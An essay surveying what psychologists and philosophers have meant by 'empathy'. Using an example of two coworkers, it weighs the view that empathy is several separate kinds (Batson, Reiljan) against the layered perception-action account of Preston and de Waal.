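# Is Empathy One Thing or Many? The Case for a Narrow Use of the Word

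## What people have meant by empathy

English speakers use "empathy" for several responses to other people: picking up their moods, sharing their feelings, working out what they think, imagining their circumstances, and caring how things go for them. The word is little more than a century old, and psychologists and philosophers have never agreed on which of these responses it refers to, or whether they are separate things or parts of one.

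### Ana and Ben

Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, do the same job. Ben loves the work and hopes to stay until he retires. Ana has wanted to leave for a year and would be relieved to get a redundancy payment. One day she watches through a glass office wall as their manager dismisses Ben. She might think or feel several quite different things.

Perhaps Ana sees only Ben's slumped shoulders at the edge of her vision. Her spirits drop, and she blames a bad night's sleep. This is *emotional contagion*. Ana has caught Ben's emotion automatically, without needing to notice that it came from him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, people in this state experience the emotion primarily as their own, as people do in a panicking crowd. When a newborn cries on hearing another newborn cry, that is probably emotional contagion too.

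Ana might instead feel sad because Ben is sad. This is *affective empathy*, feeling something because another person feels it. On the loosest use of the term, it includes contagion. Many authors also require *self-other differentiation*, which means that Ana keeps track of which feelings are her own and which are Ben's, and so knows that her sadness comes from attending to him. Some add *affective matching*, the condition that her feeling be of the same type as his. The psychologist Martin Hoffman does not require matching. For him it is enough that Ana's feelings fit Ben's situation better than they fit hers. Suppose that ten minutes earlier, Ana has read the list of dismissals but Ben has not, and she feels sad for him while he jokes with a customer on the phone. Hoffman would count that as empathy, but a defender of matching would not, because Ben is not yet sad.

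What the feeling is about also matters. To share Ben's sadness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense, Ana must be sad about the same thing he is, the loss of the job. If she is unhappy merely because she likes her friends to be happy and one of them isn't, she is reacting from her own point of view.

Ana may also work out how Ben feels. She knows what the job meant to him and concludes that he is devastated. This is *cognitive empathy*, and she can have it without feeling anything herself. The label is a little odd, because it covers any way of knowing what someone feels, while most people associate empathy with knowing it somehow from the inside.

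If Ana uses her imagination, she can do so in two ways, which here give opposite answers. In *self-oriented perspective-taking*, she imagines how she would feel in that office, and the answer is relief. In *other-oriented perspective-taking*, she imagines how Ben feels there, given what he is like, and the answer is dismay. If Ana had loved the job as Ben did, both would have given the same answer, and an onlooker could not have told which she was doing.

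*Empathic concern*, which other authors call sympathy or compassion, is feeling for someone in need and wanting what is good for them. Ana is sorry for Ben and wants things to go better for him. She need not be sad as he is; a detached recognition that he is in trouble might be enough to cause her concern. *Personal distress* is being upset by another person's suffering, but on one's own account rather than for them. When Ben begins to cry, Ana cannot bear to see it and wants only to leave the room.

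Almost all of these can occur without the others. Ana could catch Ben's sadness by contagion without knowing that he has lost his job. She could read his despair exactly and feel nothing. In self-oriented perspective-taking, she could enjoy imagining the relief she would feel in his position and then go back to work. Other-oriented perspective-taking need not produce knowledge, since she could carefully imagine Ben's position and still get him wrong (perhaps he is mostly ashamed). She could want to help while sharing none of his misery, or flee the room without wanting to help. Affective empathy is a partial exception. If an author requires Ana to know that her sadness comes from Ben's, she must at least recognize that he is sad, which already involves some cognitive empathy.

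The scene shows only that we can describe these states separately. In life they tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funeral for a friend's child. A guest may catch the sadness of the room, imagine what the close relatives feel, sympathize with their loss, and also be distressed at having to attend such a sad event when she has important things to do in her own life. One state can also lead to another. Sharing someone's distress sometimes leads to concern, and sometimes overwhelms the observer so much that only personal distress remains.

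Reiljan (2016), in *From Defining Empathy to Mapping Empathy*, lists eleven phenomena that researchers have called empathy, broadly in line with the eight that the psychologist C. Daniel Batson distinguished. Her list includes brain activity in an observer that matches the activity in a person in pain, and simply recognizing that another person has a mind. Everyday speech is just as varied. People who say they have empathy for the mentally ill may mean that they feel sorry for them. Someone who says she has empathy for a friend who has to pack a suitcase may mean that she would hate to do it herself, and a nervous flyer who asks for empathy wants others to imagine what flying is like for him. Reiljan thinks ordinary speakers manage well enough because the context makes the meaning clear, while researchers end up talking past each other.

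### From sympathy to empathy

In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about much of this and called it "sympathy", a word that then meant much more than feeling sorry for someone. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume described a tendency to receive other people's inclinations and sentiments "by communication", so that a cheerful face lifted his mood and a sorrowful one dampened it.

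Hume also proposed a mechanism. Ana would notice the outward signs of Ben's misery, in his face and his talk, and form an idea of it. In Hume's psychology, an idea differs from a feeling only in its force and liveliness. Ana's sense of herself is always present and vivid, and it makes whatever she relates to herself more vivid too. Because Ben resembles her and sits beside her, her idea of his misery grows stronger until it becomes actual misery. Greiner, in *1909*, a history of the word's arrival in English, describes this as contagion. That is fair up to a point, since Hume allowed that the person may not notice the steps. But he also held that the feeling first appears as an idea that the person attributes to someone else, which involves more than catching a mood.

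Smith argued at the beginning of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we have no immediate experience of what other people feel, so even when our brother is on the rack, we can form an idea of his sensations only by imagining what we would feel in his place. Read literally, the passage describes self-oriented perspective-taking, which would leave Ana with the wrong emotion. Smith rejected Hume's view that feelings pass from one body to another. Greiner explains that, for Smith, we sympathize by reflecting on the situation that caused the other person's feeling.

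The word "empathy" came from the German theory of art. Philosophers used *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", for the way a viewer seems to enter a cloud or a fir tree and move with its shape. Theodor Lipps (1851–1914) used the idea to explain how we know other people. Lipps thought that the sight of a column sets off inner processes in the viewer like those of moving her own body. Because her attention is on the column, she experiences the effort as being in the column. Similarly, when she sees an angry face, she instinctively tends to imitate it and to feel the anger that goes with it. Because she is unaware of this tendency, she sees the anger in the other person's face. Lipps called this "inner imitation" and believed that all recognition of other minds depended on it.

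In 1909 Edward Titchener, a British psychologist working at Cornell, offered "empathy" as an English rendering of *Einfühlung*. His example was how he himself thought of gravity, modesty and pride, not how he responded to someone in trouble. He not only saw these qualities but felt or acted them "in the mind's muscles". According to the historian Susan Lanzoni, empathy in his laboratory meant projecting imagined bodily movements and their accompanying feelings into an object, not understanding other minds.

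Titchener may not have been the first to translate *Einfühlung* as "empathy". James Ward at Cambridge did so too, and Chaney notes in *Understanding Others*, a review of Lanzoni's book, that Lanzoni dates both men's use to 1908. Aronson (2016), in *When I use a word . . . A word about empathy*, found the English word in a journal of 1895 and took it for a translation of *Einfühlung*. But the journal defines empathy as a physical quantity, a ratio involving the energy of the brain. Goranson (2013), who quoted the definition in *empathy antedated to 1895*, warned that the sense may be different, and it does look like a different word with the same spelling.

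Over the following decades the meaning nearly reversed. In psychiatry, E. Ernest Southard devised an "empathic index" (Betzler 2019, reviewing Lanzoni's *Empathy*). If a psychiatrist could not imagine behaving as the patient did, the patient was "beyond empathy" and probably schizophrenic. Critics quickly objected that the doctor might be finding only himself. In 1948 Rosalind Dymond (later Cartwright) ran some of the first tests of empathy between people. The Atlantic's *A Short History of Empathy* recounts that she deliberately rejected the old meaning of imaginative projection. From then on, empathy meant judging the other person accurately. The testers treated projecting oneself into the object, which had been the whole of empathy for Titchener, as a source of error, and sceptics asked whether their scales measured anything but projection.

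After the Second World War, "empathy" became a common word, and people used it for anything from family bonds to advertising campaigns. The psychologist and civil rights activist Kenneth Clark promoted empathy as a way to overcome racial division. By 1979 he was complaining that the subject still had no clear definition.

Psychologists disagreed about what empathy was. Some took up the old question of how we know other minds and defined empathy as a kind of understanding. Others went back to Hume and Smith and defined it as a kind of emotion, sometimes very loosely. In 1969, Ezra Stotland defined it as an observer's "reacting emotionally because he perceives that another is experiencing" an emotion or is about to. If Ana sees Ben's misery and reacts with envy that he gets to leave, she has empathized with him by Stotland's definition. Later psychologists drew finer distinctions, largely to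 exclude such cases.

### What exists, and what to call it

*Key Concepts in Philosophy*, a series with a volume on empathy, advises keeping the history of the phenomenon separate from the history of the term. People could presumably imagine themselves into another's position long before anyone had a word for it. The same separation helps with the present dispute. One question is which states Ana can be in, what produces each of them, and whether any depends on another. Observation and experiment can answer that. The other question is which of those states should be called "empathy". Two researchers might agree on every fact about Ana and still disagree about this, in which case they would have to argue about clarity, usefulness or what speakers already mean.

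A dispute about empathy can look larger than it is when people don't separate questions about human beings from questions about the word. The psychologist Paul Bloom has written of empathy that "from a moral standpoint, we're better off without it". He uses the word to mean feeling what you believe other people feel. Lanzoni counts both emotion and reason as elements of empathy, and Betzler points out that on Lanzoni's view nobody can be simply for or against it. This disagreement is partly about human beings and partly about the word, though the two parts can't be separated perfectly. When the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed "semblance" instead of "empathy" as the translation of *Einfühlung*, he also had a different idea of what he was translating, and Betzler observes that quarrels over terms in that period were often like this.

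A *natural kind* is a category whose members are alike enough that findings about some of them can be extended to the rest. Gold is a natural kind, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample has learned it for all of them. Things that weigh less than a kilogram do not form a natural kind. If empathy were a natural kind, we could learn something about people who imagine each other's circumstances by studying people who catch each other's moods. Reiljan argues that "empathy" does not refer to a single natural kind, but she keeps the word and uses it for several kinds.

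Three moral terms also need defining, because a listener who hears that an animal or a machine has empathy may take this as a claim about its moral status. A *moral agent* is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A *moral subject* is a being that can act for moral reasons, whether or not anyone can hold it responsible. A being has *moral standing* if others owe it consideration for its own sake. Ana is an agent and a subject and has standing, while a newborn has only standing. A three-year-old who brings Ben her toy rabbit because he is crying may well be acting for a moral reason, though nobody would have blamed her if she had walked past.

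Five answers to the question of what "empathy" should name are worth examining, and most of them also involve a view of the facts. On the *kinds view*, several independent phenomena are each a kind of empathy and do not add up to one thing, so Ana might have three sorts of empathy for Ben at once. On the *layered view*, they are levels or components of one thing. Zaki (2016) takes this view in *Empathy*, defining empathy as the ability and tendency to share and understand others' internal states, with related but distinct components. On the *narrow view*, the word names only one specified process or combination of processes. The philosopher Amy Coplan, for instance, requires other-oriented perspective-taking, affective matching and self-other differentiation together. On the *moral restriction*, only the kind that matters morally counts as empathy, and anyone who adopts this view still has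 to say which of Ana's states that is. Eliminativists would drop the word and call contagion, concern and the rest by their own names. Reiljan reports that some researchers already prefer to avoid the word.

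## The view that empathy is several separate things

Anyone who holds the kinds view must defend both that Ana's responses to Ben are separate phenomena and that "empathy" is still a sensible name for each of them. Batson (2011) argues in *These Things Called Empathy* that the phenomena are separate, and Reiljan argues for keeping the name.

### Batson's eight phenomena

Imagine, Batson suggests, that you are having lunch with a friend. She stares into space, then begins to cry and explains that she is losing her job because her employer is downsizing. She isn't angry, she says, only hurt and a bit scared. You are sorry for her. You also remember talk of job cuts where you work, which makes you uneasy, and for a moment you are relieved that it was her and not you. Batson uses the scene to distinguish eight things that people have called empathy:

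1. Knowing what your friend thinks and feels. Here that is easy, because she tells you.
2. Adopting her posture or expression, or having brain activity that matches hers.
3. Coming to feel as she feels, so that you are hurt and scared too.
4. Projecting yourself into her situation, as a painter might project himself into a dead tree on a windy hillside. This is the *Einfühlung* of Lipps and Titchener.
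5. Imagining how she thinks and feels, given her character and what she has said (other-oriented perspective-taking).
6. Imagining how you would think and feel in her place (self-oriented perspective-taking).
7. Feeling distress at the sight of her suffering (personal distress).
8. Feeling for her (empathic concern). You might be sad for her although what she feels is fear.

Batson's count of eight is questionable. He admits that projecting yourself into your friend's situation is rather like imagining how you would feel in her place. He distinguishes them because the first idea came from the theory of art and the second from the study of how people deal with each other, and because the self is more prominent in the second. The ideas' separate origins are a weak reason to count two mental states.

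Batson's more important claim is that the eight are not "elements, aspects, facets, or components" of a single thing. An attitude does have components. For example, a voter's attitude to nuclear power might include her beliefs and feelings about it and what she is inclined to do about it. Batson thinks that the eight states do not combine into a larger state in this way, and that each can exist without the others.

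Batson supports this mostly by showing that we can describe each state without describing the others, which isn't quite enough. We can also describe the voter's belief without describing her feeling, though both belong to one attitude. To rule out that the states are parts of a larger whole, we would need to know what produces each one and whether people can lose one while keeping another. "Stand-alone" also cannot mean that no state depends on any other, since Batson says you cannot feel for your friend unless you believe something about how she is.

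### Knowing and caring

Batson thinks the word came to cover so many states partly because researchers used empathy to answer two different questions. One is how a person can tell what another is thinking and feeling. The other is what leads people to respond to suffering with sensitivity and care. Many researchers worked on one question without any interest in the other.

Knowing your friend's state can't explain how you come to know it. Batson counts five possible explanations: copying her posture or brain activity, feeling as she feels, projecting yourself into her situation, and the two sorts of perspective-taking. Some theories combine several of them. According to simulation theorists, you might imagine yourself in her place, come to feel hurt and scared, and conclude from your own feeling that she feels the same. Or your body and brain might copy hers automatically, and the copying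 might produce a feeling from which you learn her state. "Theory theorists" think you can work out how she must feel without feeling it yourself, by applying what you know about people in general and about her. Personal distress and empathic concern don't explain how you know her state, because both are reactions to what you already believe about her.

Empathic concern is the usual answer to the question about care. Personal distress can also make people help, but Batson argues that they are then trying to relieve their own distress, so they may not help if they can leave. He cites a study by Milner, Halsey and Fultz (1995) of parents' reactions to a crying infant. Parents at high risk of abusing a child reported distress more often, while low-risk parents reported more sympathy and compassion.

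Most of the other states can lead to concern, but concern requires only the belief about how your friend is. That belief needn't be true, though if it is false, your help may well be misguided. Sharing her feelings can get in the way of concern. A passenger who catches the nervousness of others on a rough flight, and then attends to his own nerves, is likely to feel less for them. If you start crying at lunch too, Batson thinks it is probably because you are sorry for your friend, and he doubts that copying her tears made you sorry.

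Batson finds no historical or logical basis for preferring one way of labelling the eight to another, and advises researchers to say which labels they are using and stick to them. A researcher could follow that advice and call only one of the eight "empathy", so the kinds view needs a further argument to show that several of them can share the name.

### Several natural kinds under one word

Reiljan's main opponent, Amy Coplan, objects that the so-called subtypes of empathy differ too much in their causes, effects, feel and underlying brain processes to be types of one thing. Reiljan agrees that they have no common essence, but she denies that this is a reason to reserve the name for one of them. She takes her argument from research on emotion.

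People say they are afraid of spiders and of failing an exam. Fear of a spider can be automatic and almost wholly bodily, while fear of failing an exam depends more on thought. In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett reviewed evidence against the assumption that emotions such as fear and anger have boundaries in nature. If she is right, no cause, effect, feeling or brain process is common to all cases of fear and unique to them, so a finding about fear of spiders may not apply to fear of exams.

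The philosopher Andrea Scarantino recommends that scientists split the category of fear rather than stop talking about it. Fear as a whole may not be a natural kind, but there may be several natural kinds of fear, each uniform enough to support its own generalizations. Reiljan explains that a natural kind in this sense can depend on human society, so even money could be one.

A category must pass a second test to count as a natural kind *of fear*. Its members must largely be things that people already call fear, a requirement Scarantino calls the similarity condition. A category that failed this test might be just as important to science, but it would be a natural kind of something else. The condition also gives sensible results for empathy. Suppose psychologists found that the envy people feel when a colleague gets out of a job they hate is always the same sort of state, with the same causes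 and effects. That envy would be a natural kind, but not a natural kind of empathy, because hardly anyone would call it that.

The argument about emotion is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think everyday emotion categories are uniform enough to be natural kinds. If they are right about fear, Reiljan's analogy fails, but her claim about empathy might still hold. A spider and an exam are at least both threats to the person who fears them, while copying a posture, knowing a thought and being sorry for someone seem to have much less in common.

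Reiljan's other analogy is memory. Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which we are conscious of having, from implicit memory, which includes skills such as tying shoelaces. Damage to the temporal lobe and certain other regions can severely impair a patient's explicit memory. The patient may still button his shirt easily, and even learn a new skill without remembering learning it. Some people with dementia show roughly the opposite pattern, recalling past events fairly well but not how to turn on the lights. Simple kinds of learning also depend on different brain regions. Rabbits that repeatedly get a puff of air in the eye after a signal learn to blink at the signal alone, unless their cerebellum is damaged. Learned fear depends on the amygdala instead. Yet researchers call all of this memory, and Reiljan thinks this is because it is all related in some way to what people ordinarily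 mean by the word.

This shows that a science can manage with one word for several kinds of thing, but it is weaker evidence that empathy is such a case. In each example of memory, an earlier event affects what the patient or the rabbit can recall or do later, even if the examples have nothing in common in the brain. It is hard to think of a similar function that contagion, mind-reading and concern all share. The memory researchers could also point to patients who had lost one ability and kept another, and a defender of separate kinds of empathy needs similar evidence.

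### The empathy map

Reiljan proposes that researchers map empathy instead of trying to define it. Each entry would be a kind of empathy or a process that contributes to one, with an exact definition in an accompanying list. A solid line between two entries means that one cannot occur without the other, or is a form of it. A dashed line means that one may lead to the other, or be part of it, but need not. In her preliminary version, a solid line connects affective empathy to affective matching, because most definitions of affective empathy require the match. A dashed line runs from cognitive to affective empathy, because Ana may become sad by working out that Ben is sad, but she might also become sad without working anything out.

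A kind can be made up of other kinds, as water is made up of hydrogen and oxygen. Some researchers will want to study affective empathy in general, and others only the sort that requires thought, so they need different terms. Reiljan gives the example of studies on whether the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, is involved in affective empathy. Their results have been inconsistent, possibly because the researchers were measuring different things under the same name.

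The map is also meant to show where a single term covers two things. The present-day researcher Adam Smith defined "direct emotional empathy" as coming to feel what another person feels without any reasoning, whether or not one knows where the feeling came from. Reiljan compares this with contagion, in which one doesn't know the source, and concludes that Smith's term covers two states. In the first, someone feels cheerful in cheerful company without realizing why. In the second, someone sees at once that a friend is happy and is happy with her. Reiljan would keep Smith's term for the second state and call the first contagion.

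Two definitions of empathy conflict only if they describe the same phenomenon. The philosopher Dan Zahavi holds that we can simply see that someone is happy when she smiles at her husband, without imagining her position or sharing her joy, and he calls this empathy. A psychologist who defines empathy as sharing an emotion doesn't need to refute him, because Zahavi is explaining how we understand people and the psychologist is explaining how we come to feel as they do. On this view, the two definitions describe separate phenomena.

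The things called empathy can also have different standards of success. Reiljan describes a woman who is afraid of flying but flies regularly. She might feel understood by a close friend who is proud of her as she boards, and also by a stranger in the next seat who is worried for her. The success of interactional empathy, Reiljan's term for the kind we expect from each other in daily life, depends on whether the woman feels understood by someone who is sincerely trying to understand her. But her opinion doesn't determine whether the stranger shares her fear.

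### Read's dimensions and their moral uses

The kinds view appeals to moral philosophers because it may explain some of their disagreement about empathy. Defenders of empathy say it is crucial to moral judgement, motivation and development, and to close relationships. Critics say it is biased and often fails to move anyone to act. Read (2019), in *A typology of empathy and its many moral forms*, suggests that the two sides often talk past each other because they mean different things by empathy. She sorts forms of empathy by how prominent their affective, cognitive and motivational dimensions are, and argues that each form is suited to some moral tasks and unsuited to others.

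In *The Nature of Empathy*, Spaulding, Svetlova and Read describe the affective dimension as affective empathy in the loose sense that includes contagion. Their cognitive dimension is cognitive empathy, which comes in degrees, since I may know that you are scared without knowing what you are scared of. Their motivational dimension is being moved to help, or to respond in some other fitting way. It has to be separate from the affective one because sharing your fear might make me help you or paralyse me.

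The critics' complaints about bias and weak motivation apply mainly to shared feeling with little or no understanding behind it. Spaulding and colleagues suggest that even this form might be morally important if it helped other dimensions of empathy to develop, but they leave whether it does to future research. Different tasks call for different balances of feeling and understanding. Batson observes that the helping professions tend to stress accurate knowledge of what a patient feels, because nobody can treat a need they haven't recognized and because strong emotion may interfere with treating it. The friend at lunch would probably want more than to have their feelings correctly identified.

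This supports the practical side of the kinds view, which is that it makes little sense to ask whether empathy is good for morality without saying which form. But having several dimensions doesn't divide empathy into kinds, just as having pitch and loudness doesn't divide sound into two kinds. Spaulding and colleagues call empathy one complex response with several dimensions, which puts them closer to the layered view. They also treat empathic concern as related to empathy but distinct from it, because it is feeling *for* someone and not *with* them. This boundary is odd, because wanting to help Ben can then be part of empathizing with him while being sorry for him cannot.

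### What makes them all empathy?

A defender of the kinds view has to explain why the kinds are all kinds of empathy if they share no essence. Reiljan compares them to analytic and continental philosophy. She thinks the two traditions have nothing essential in common, but are similar enough to each other, and different enough from other disciplines, that we call both philosophy.

It is hard to say in what respect the kinds of empathy are similar enough. They might all be responses to another person's state of mind, but so are envy and gloating. They might all help to answer one of Batson's two questions. But you can find out how a friend feels by asking her, and a sense of duty may lead you to look after her, and neither asking nor duty is empathy. Similarity alone doesn't draw the boundary where Reiljan wants it, so she has to rely mostly on everyday usage. Her rule is that something is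 a kind of empathy if most or all of its instances can sensibly be called "empathy" in English.

Usage is not a very reliable guide. Barnes (2021), in a dissertation on how people apply the idea of empathy in different settings, found it "conceptually amorphous". Usage also changes. In 1909 the rule would have favoured feeling gravity "in the mind's muscles" and would probably have left out being sorry for Ben, though neither state has changed since. Reiljan allows that researchers may later find reasons to exclude something that passes her test. They could also make the entries conditional, showing where perspective-taking would go if it is a kind of empathy. That would let them continue with the map, but it wouldn't settle what belongs on it.

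Common usage is enough to justify keeping "empathy" as a heading that helps scientists find each other's work. Their generalizations are about the separate kinds of empathy, and would hold just as well under a different heading. Usage does not justify applying a finding about one kind to another, which a shared name makes easy to do by accident.

In a well-known 1976 experiment, Sagi and Hoffman played recordings to babies one or two days old. Babies who heard another infant cry cried more than those who heard an artificial cry or nothing. Sagi and Hoffman interpreted this as a "rudimentary empathic distress reaction", and many others have agreed. Batson objects that the babies may have been competing. They were an hour or more from their next feed, and crying might have brought food or comfort sooner. He points out that when one chick in a nest starts cheeping and the rest join in, nobody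 is likely to think of empathy. Spaulding and colleagues note that the babies may also have cried because the sound of a newborn's cry is simply unpleasant. Even if the babies did catch another infant's distress, that would be evidence of contagion. The word "empathic" suggests that they also had the beginnings of concern, which the experiment would not show.

Reiljan accepts that the choice between her view and dropping the word "empathy" is "essentially a terminological one", since both sides believe in the same distinct phenomena. She has decent reasons for keeping the word as a heading for them. It connects the research to its past, and to people's wish to understand what they are asking for when they ask someone to empathize with them.

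In *The War for Kindness*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki likewise describes empathy as "not really one thing at all" but an umbrella term for sharing, thinking about and caring about other people's feelings. He then calls these "pieces", which raises the question of what they are pieces of.

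## The view that empathy is one thing with layers

The best-known account of contagion, perspective-taking and concern as parts of one thing comes from the psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal. In *Empathy: Its ultimate and proximate bases* (2002), they proposed that a single mechanism underlies all three. They complained that researchers had stressed the distinctions "to the point of distraction" because nobody had identified that mechanism.

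### The perception-action model

According to an older idea about movement, the brain uses some of the same representations to perceive an action as to perform it. The model extends this idea to emotion. A representation here is a pattern of brain activity that a particular thing reliably triggers and that experience gradually changes. Ana has one for sadness, built from the times she has been sad, and others for Ben and for losing a job.

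When Ana sees Ben through the glass and pays attention to him, the sight activates her own representations of Ben, his state and his situation. She doesn't have to intend this or be aware of it. Those representations are linked to the bodily responses that go with sadness, so activating them either produces the responses or primes them, making them easier to set off. Her face falls, her throat tightens and she begins to feel sad. She may also inhibit the process, chiefly through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, so that an onlooker might see no reaction. Hearing about Ben's dismissal or imagining it can start the same process, which is how Preston and de Waal fit perspective-taking into the model.

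People tend to respond more strongly to someone who is familiar or similar to them, or whose situation they have been in themselves. According to the model, this is because in each case their representations are richer and closer to the other person's. Preston and de Waal cite a 1975 experiment by Dennis Krebs, in which men observed another person winning money or getting electric shocks. Men whom Krebs had led to believe they were similar to the person had stronger physical reactions. They also identified with him more, reported more distress at the shocks and helped him more.

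The model implies that "there is no empathy that is not projection", since Ana has only her own representations to use. She will be accurate about Ben to the extent that hers resemble his or include information about him. On this account, the mid-century testers who treated projection as a source of error were worried about projection onto people unlike oneself. Ana's case is awkward for the model because Ben's face should activate her representation of sadness, while the news of his dismissal should activate thoughts of a redundancy payment and relief. Knowing Ben well should help her, but the model doesn't specify how much she must know before his dismay outweighs her relief.

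Preston and de Waal define empathy as any process in which attending to another's state produces a state in the observer that fits the other's state or situation better than it fits the observer's own previous one. They intend this definition to include contagion, sympathy, cognitive empathy and even helping.

### The Russian doll

De Waal (2008), in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, arranges these phenomena like nested Russian dolls. The perception-action mechanism is at the core, and its simplest product is emotional contagion. The next layer is sympathetic concern, de Waal's term for empathic concern together with attempts to make the other feel better. The outermost layer is perspective-taking, which allows help to fit the other's particular needs. If Ana had only the core, her spirits would drop. With the next layer, she would grasp that Ben was the one in trouble and put an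 arm around him. With the outermost, she might realize that he will want to tell his wife himself, and so keep the news quiet until he has.

Self-other differentiation increases towards the outside of the doll. The doll's other half represents imitation, from copying movements at the core to true imitation at the edge. Both halves share the core mechanism, so de Waal expects empathic people to be good mimics. He cites a finding that highly empathic people do more unconscious copying.

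His full definition of empathy has three parts: being affected by another's emotional state and sharing it, assessing the reasons for it, and identifying with the other by adopting their perspective. Yet he uses the word even when only the first part is present, because he believes "all of these elements are evolutionarily connected" (quoted in Reiljan). He also thinks that a definition that begins with perspective-taking cuts empathy off from its possible precursors.

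Perspective-taking by itself, however, is "hardly empathy", according to de Waal, because without emotional engagement it could lead to torture as easily as to helping. In *Empathy in Primates and Other Mammals*, de Waal (2011) calls it secondary even in human beings. On this view, Ana has some empathy for Ben if she catches his mood but thinks she just slept badly, and none if she reads his despair exactly but feels nothing.

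### Hoffman's outcomes and Decety's components

Preston and de Waal took much of their wording from Hoffman, who requires only that a person's feelings fit another's situation better than they fit her own. But they define empathy by the process that produces it, while Hoffman defines it by its outcome. If Ana is sad for Ben because she has seen the list of dismissals and he hasn't, Hoffman counts that as empathy, whatever process produced her sadness. A perception-action theorist has to explain why seeing Ben joke on the phone didn't cheer her up. The theorist can plausibly say that Ana's representation of losing a job was stronger than her representation of his good mood, but then her sadness depends mostly on what she knows.

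Hoffman allows five routes to the outcome. *Ternary Moral Empathy Model from the Perspective of Intersubjective Phenomenology* lists three automatic ones (mimicry, conditioning and direct association) and two that need more thought (mediated association and perspective-taking). Ana's face might copy Ben's and make her sad. Ben's slumped shoulders might depress her because slumped shoulders have accompanied bad news before, or the scene might remind her of her own dismissal. She might only read Ben's email about his dismissal and think of his misery because of his words, or she might imagine herself in his position. These routes have little in common except their outcome. That makes Hoffman's definition easy to apply, but it gives us no reason to expect findings about one route to hold for another.

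The neuroscientist Jean Decety treats empathy as a construct, a single name for an ability that several processes together make possible. Reiljan quotes his view that studying its basis in the brain "would be worthless without breaking down this construct into component processes". He argues that empathy draws on many brain structures and systems and does not correspond to any one region. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025), a handbook chapter, also divides empathy into components, namely contagion, empathic concern and perspective-taking. Catching another's pain often leads to helping, but this depends on how close the two individuals are and whether they belong to the same group.

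Decety and de Waal both think of empathy as one thing with parts, but they would describe a crying newborn differently. Decety defines empathy as an ability to recognize what others feel, with at least a minimal distinction between self and other. If the newborn has merely caught another's distress and can't tell whose it is, she shows a component of empathy but not empathy itself. De Waal would call her response empathy in its simplest form. Hoffman's outcome definition also seems to count her response as empathy, provided she has nothing of her own to cry about, though by 2000 he was calling her cry only a "rudimentary precursor of empathic distress".

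### The case for one thing

Parts of one thing can look very different, as a plant's roots and leaves do, so the differences Batson lists don't refute the layered view. Defenders of this view point to the parts' common descent and development, and to how they ordinarily work together.

De Waal thinks empathy began with parental care. Birds and mammals that were alert to the needs of their young, and affected by them, would have left more offspring than indifferent ones. Once the capacity existed, animals could use it with companions as well as their young. Later growth of the prefrontal cortex added control and working memory, so an observer could keep another's trouble in mind without being overcome by it, or think about it when the other was not there. On this account, evolution added perspective-taking to contagion rather than replacing contagion with a separate faculty.

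Children seem to go through a similar sequence. Babies cry when others cry. After their first year, children begin to help, even when they are upset themselves, and as they grow older they become less distressed and help more appropriately. *The Role of Executive Functions in the Development of Empathy* matches the doll's core with the mimicry and contagion of Hoffman's infants, and its outer layers with the later control of emotion. De Waal adds that children start to recognize themselves in a mirror at about the time they show more advanced forms of empathy, and that the association holds when researchers control for age. This fits his claim that the outer layers need self-other differentiation, but it doesn't show that they need contagion.

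The parts also work together. Ben's distress gets Ana's attention and gives her a stake in his welfare. She assesses the situation to learn what is wrong, and takes his perspective to get an idea of what would help. Without the feeling, she may not help him. *Mammalian empathy* (De Waal and Preston, 2017) cites experiments in which anti-anxiety drugs suppressed consolation and helping in animals.

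Krebs's experiment is the kind of evidence that would best support the layered view. If similarity increases bodily arousal, distress and helping together, then we can learn about one part of empathy by studying another, as we should be able to if empathy is a natural kind. But similarity could cause each of these effects separately. We may also help people similar to us because we like them more or expect them to return the favour, regardless of any feelings we catch from them.

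### Does common ancestry make one kind?

Two of the bones in a mammal's middle ear evolved from bones that formed the jaw joint in its distant ancestors. Knowing this helps anatomists understand the ear, but studying how mammals hear won't explain how lizards chew. Common ancestry gives a reason to look for shared properties, but it doesn't establish that they exist.

For Preston and de Waal, the cases of empathy belong together because they share a mechanism, not just an ancestry. They note that a school of fish could flee together simply because each fish keeps a fixed distance from its neighbours. Alarm would appear to spread, but they would not count this as empathy because it would not involve the perception-action mechanism.

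The mechanism does not define empathy by itself, because too many other things share it. Preston and de Waal say that it also helps animals to model competitors and predators, and a monkey that anticipates where a leopard will spring is not empathizing with the leopard. Imitation has the same core in de Waal's own diagram, but he doesn't call learning a dance step a layer of empathy. In a commentary published with the 2002 paper, the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Dacher Keltner objected that the mechanism might be a precursor of empathy without being the same thing. To separate empathy from the rest, one has to add Hoffman's condition on outcomes, that the observer ends up with a feeling that suits the other's state or situation.

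Anderson and Keltner also doubted that the mechanism explains when empathy occurs. They argued that empathy's main function is to form and maintain social bonds, so people should empathize more with friends than with enemies, even enemies they know just as well. Preston and de Waal can reply that we attend more to those we depend on. This is reasonable, but it means that rich representations aren't enough and the motive for attending also matters.

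The evolutionary history is uncertain. Mafessoni and Lachmann (2019), in *The complexity of understanding others as the evolutionary origin of empathy*, used game theory to model how strategies for predicting others' behaviour might evolve. In complex environments, observers benefited from interpreting others' behaviour with the same mechanisms that produce their own. But unless an observer inhibits those mechanisms, it will also start to do what it sees. Contagion might therefore be a side effect of a way of understanding others, rather than the basis from which understanding later evolved. The two would still be connected, but in a different order from the one de Waal suggests.

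### Do the outer layers need the core?

The doll metaphor suggests that each layer depends on the ones inside it. This could mean that perspective-taking and concern evolved from contagion, that they normally work with it, or that they cannot work without it. Evidence for the first two claims doesn't establish the third. Similarly, most babies crawl before they walk, but some who never crawl still walk well.

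The order of development is also less clear than the doll implies. According to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, experiments show that infants can distinguish a recording of their own cries from another baby's, and researchers can detect concern for people in distress by three months. If so, children show some self-other differentiation and some concern long before they begin to help. Contagion might still come first, since newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, but the gap may be only weeks.

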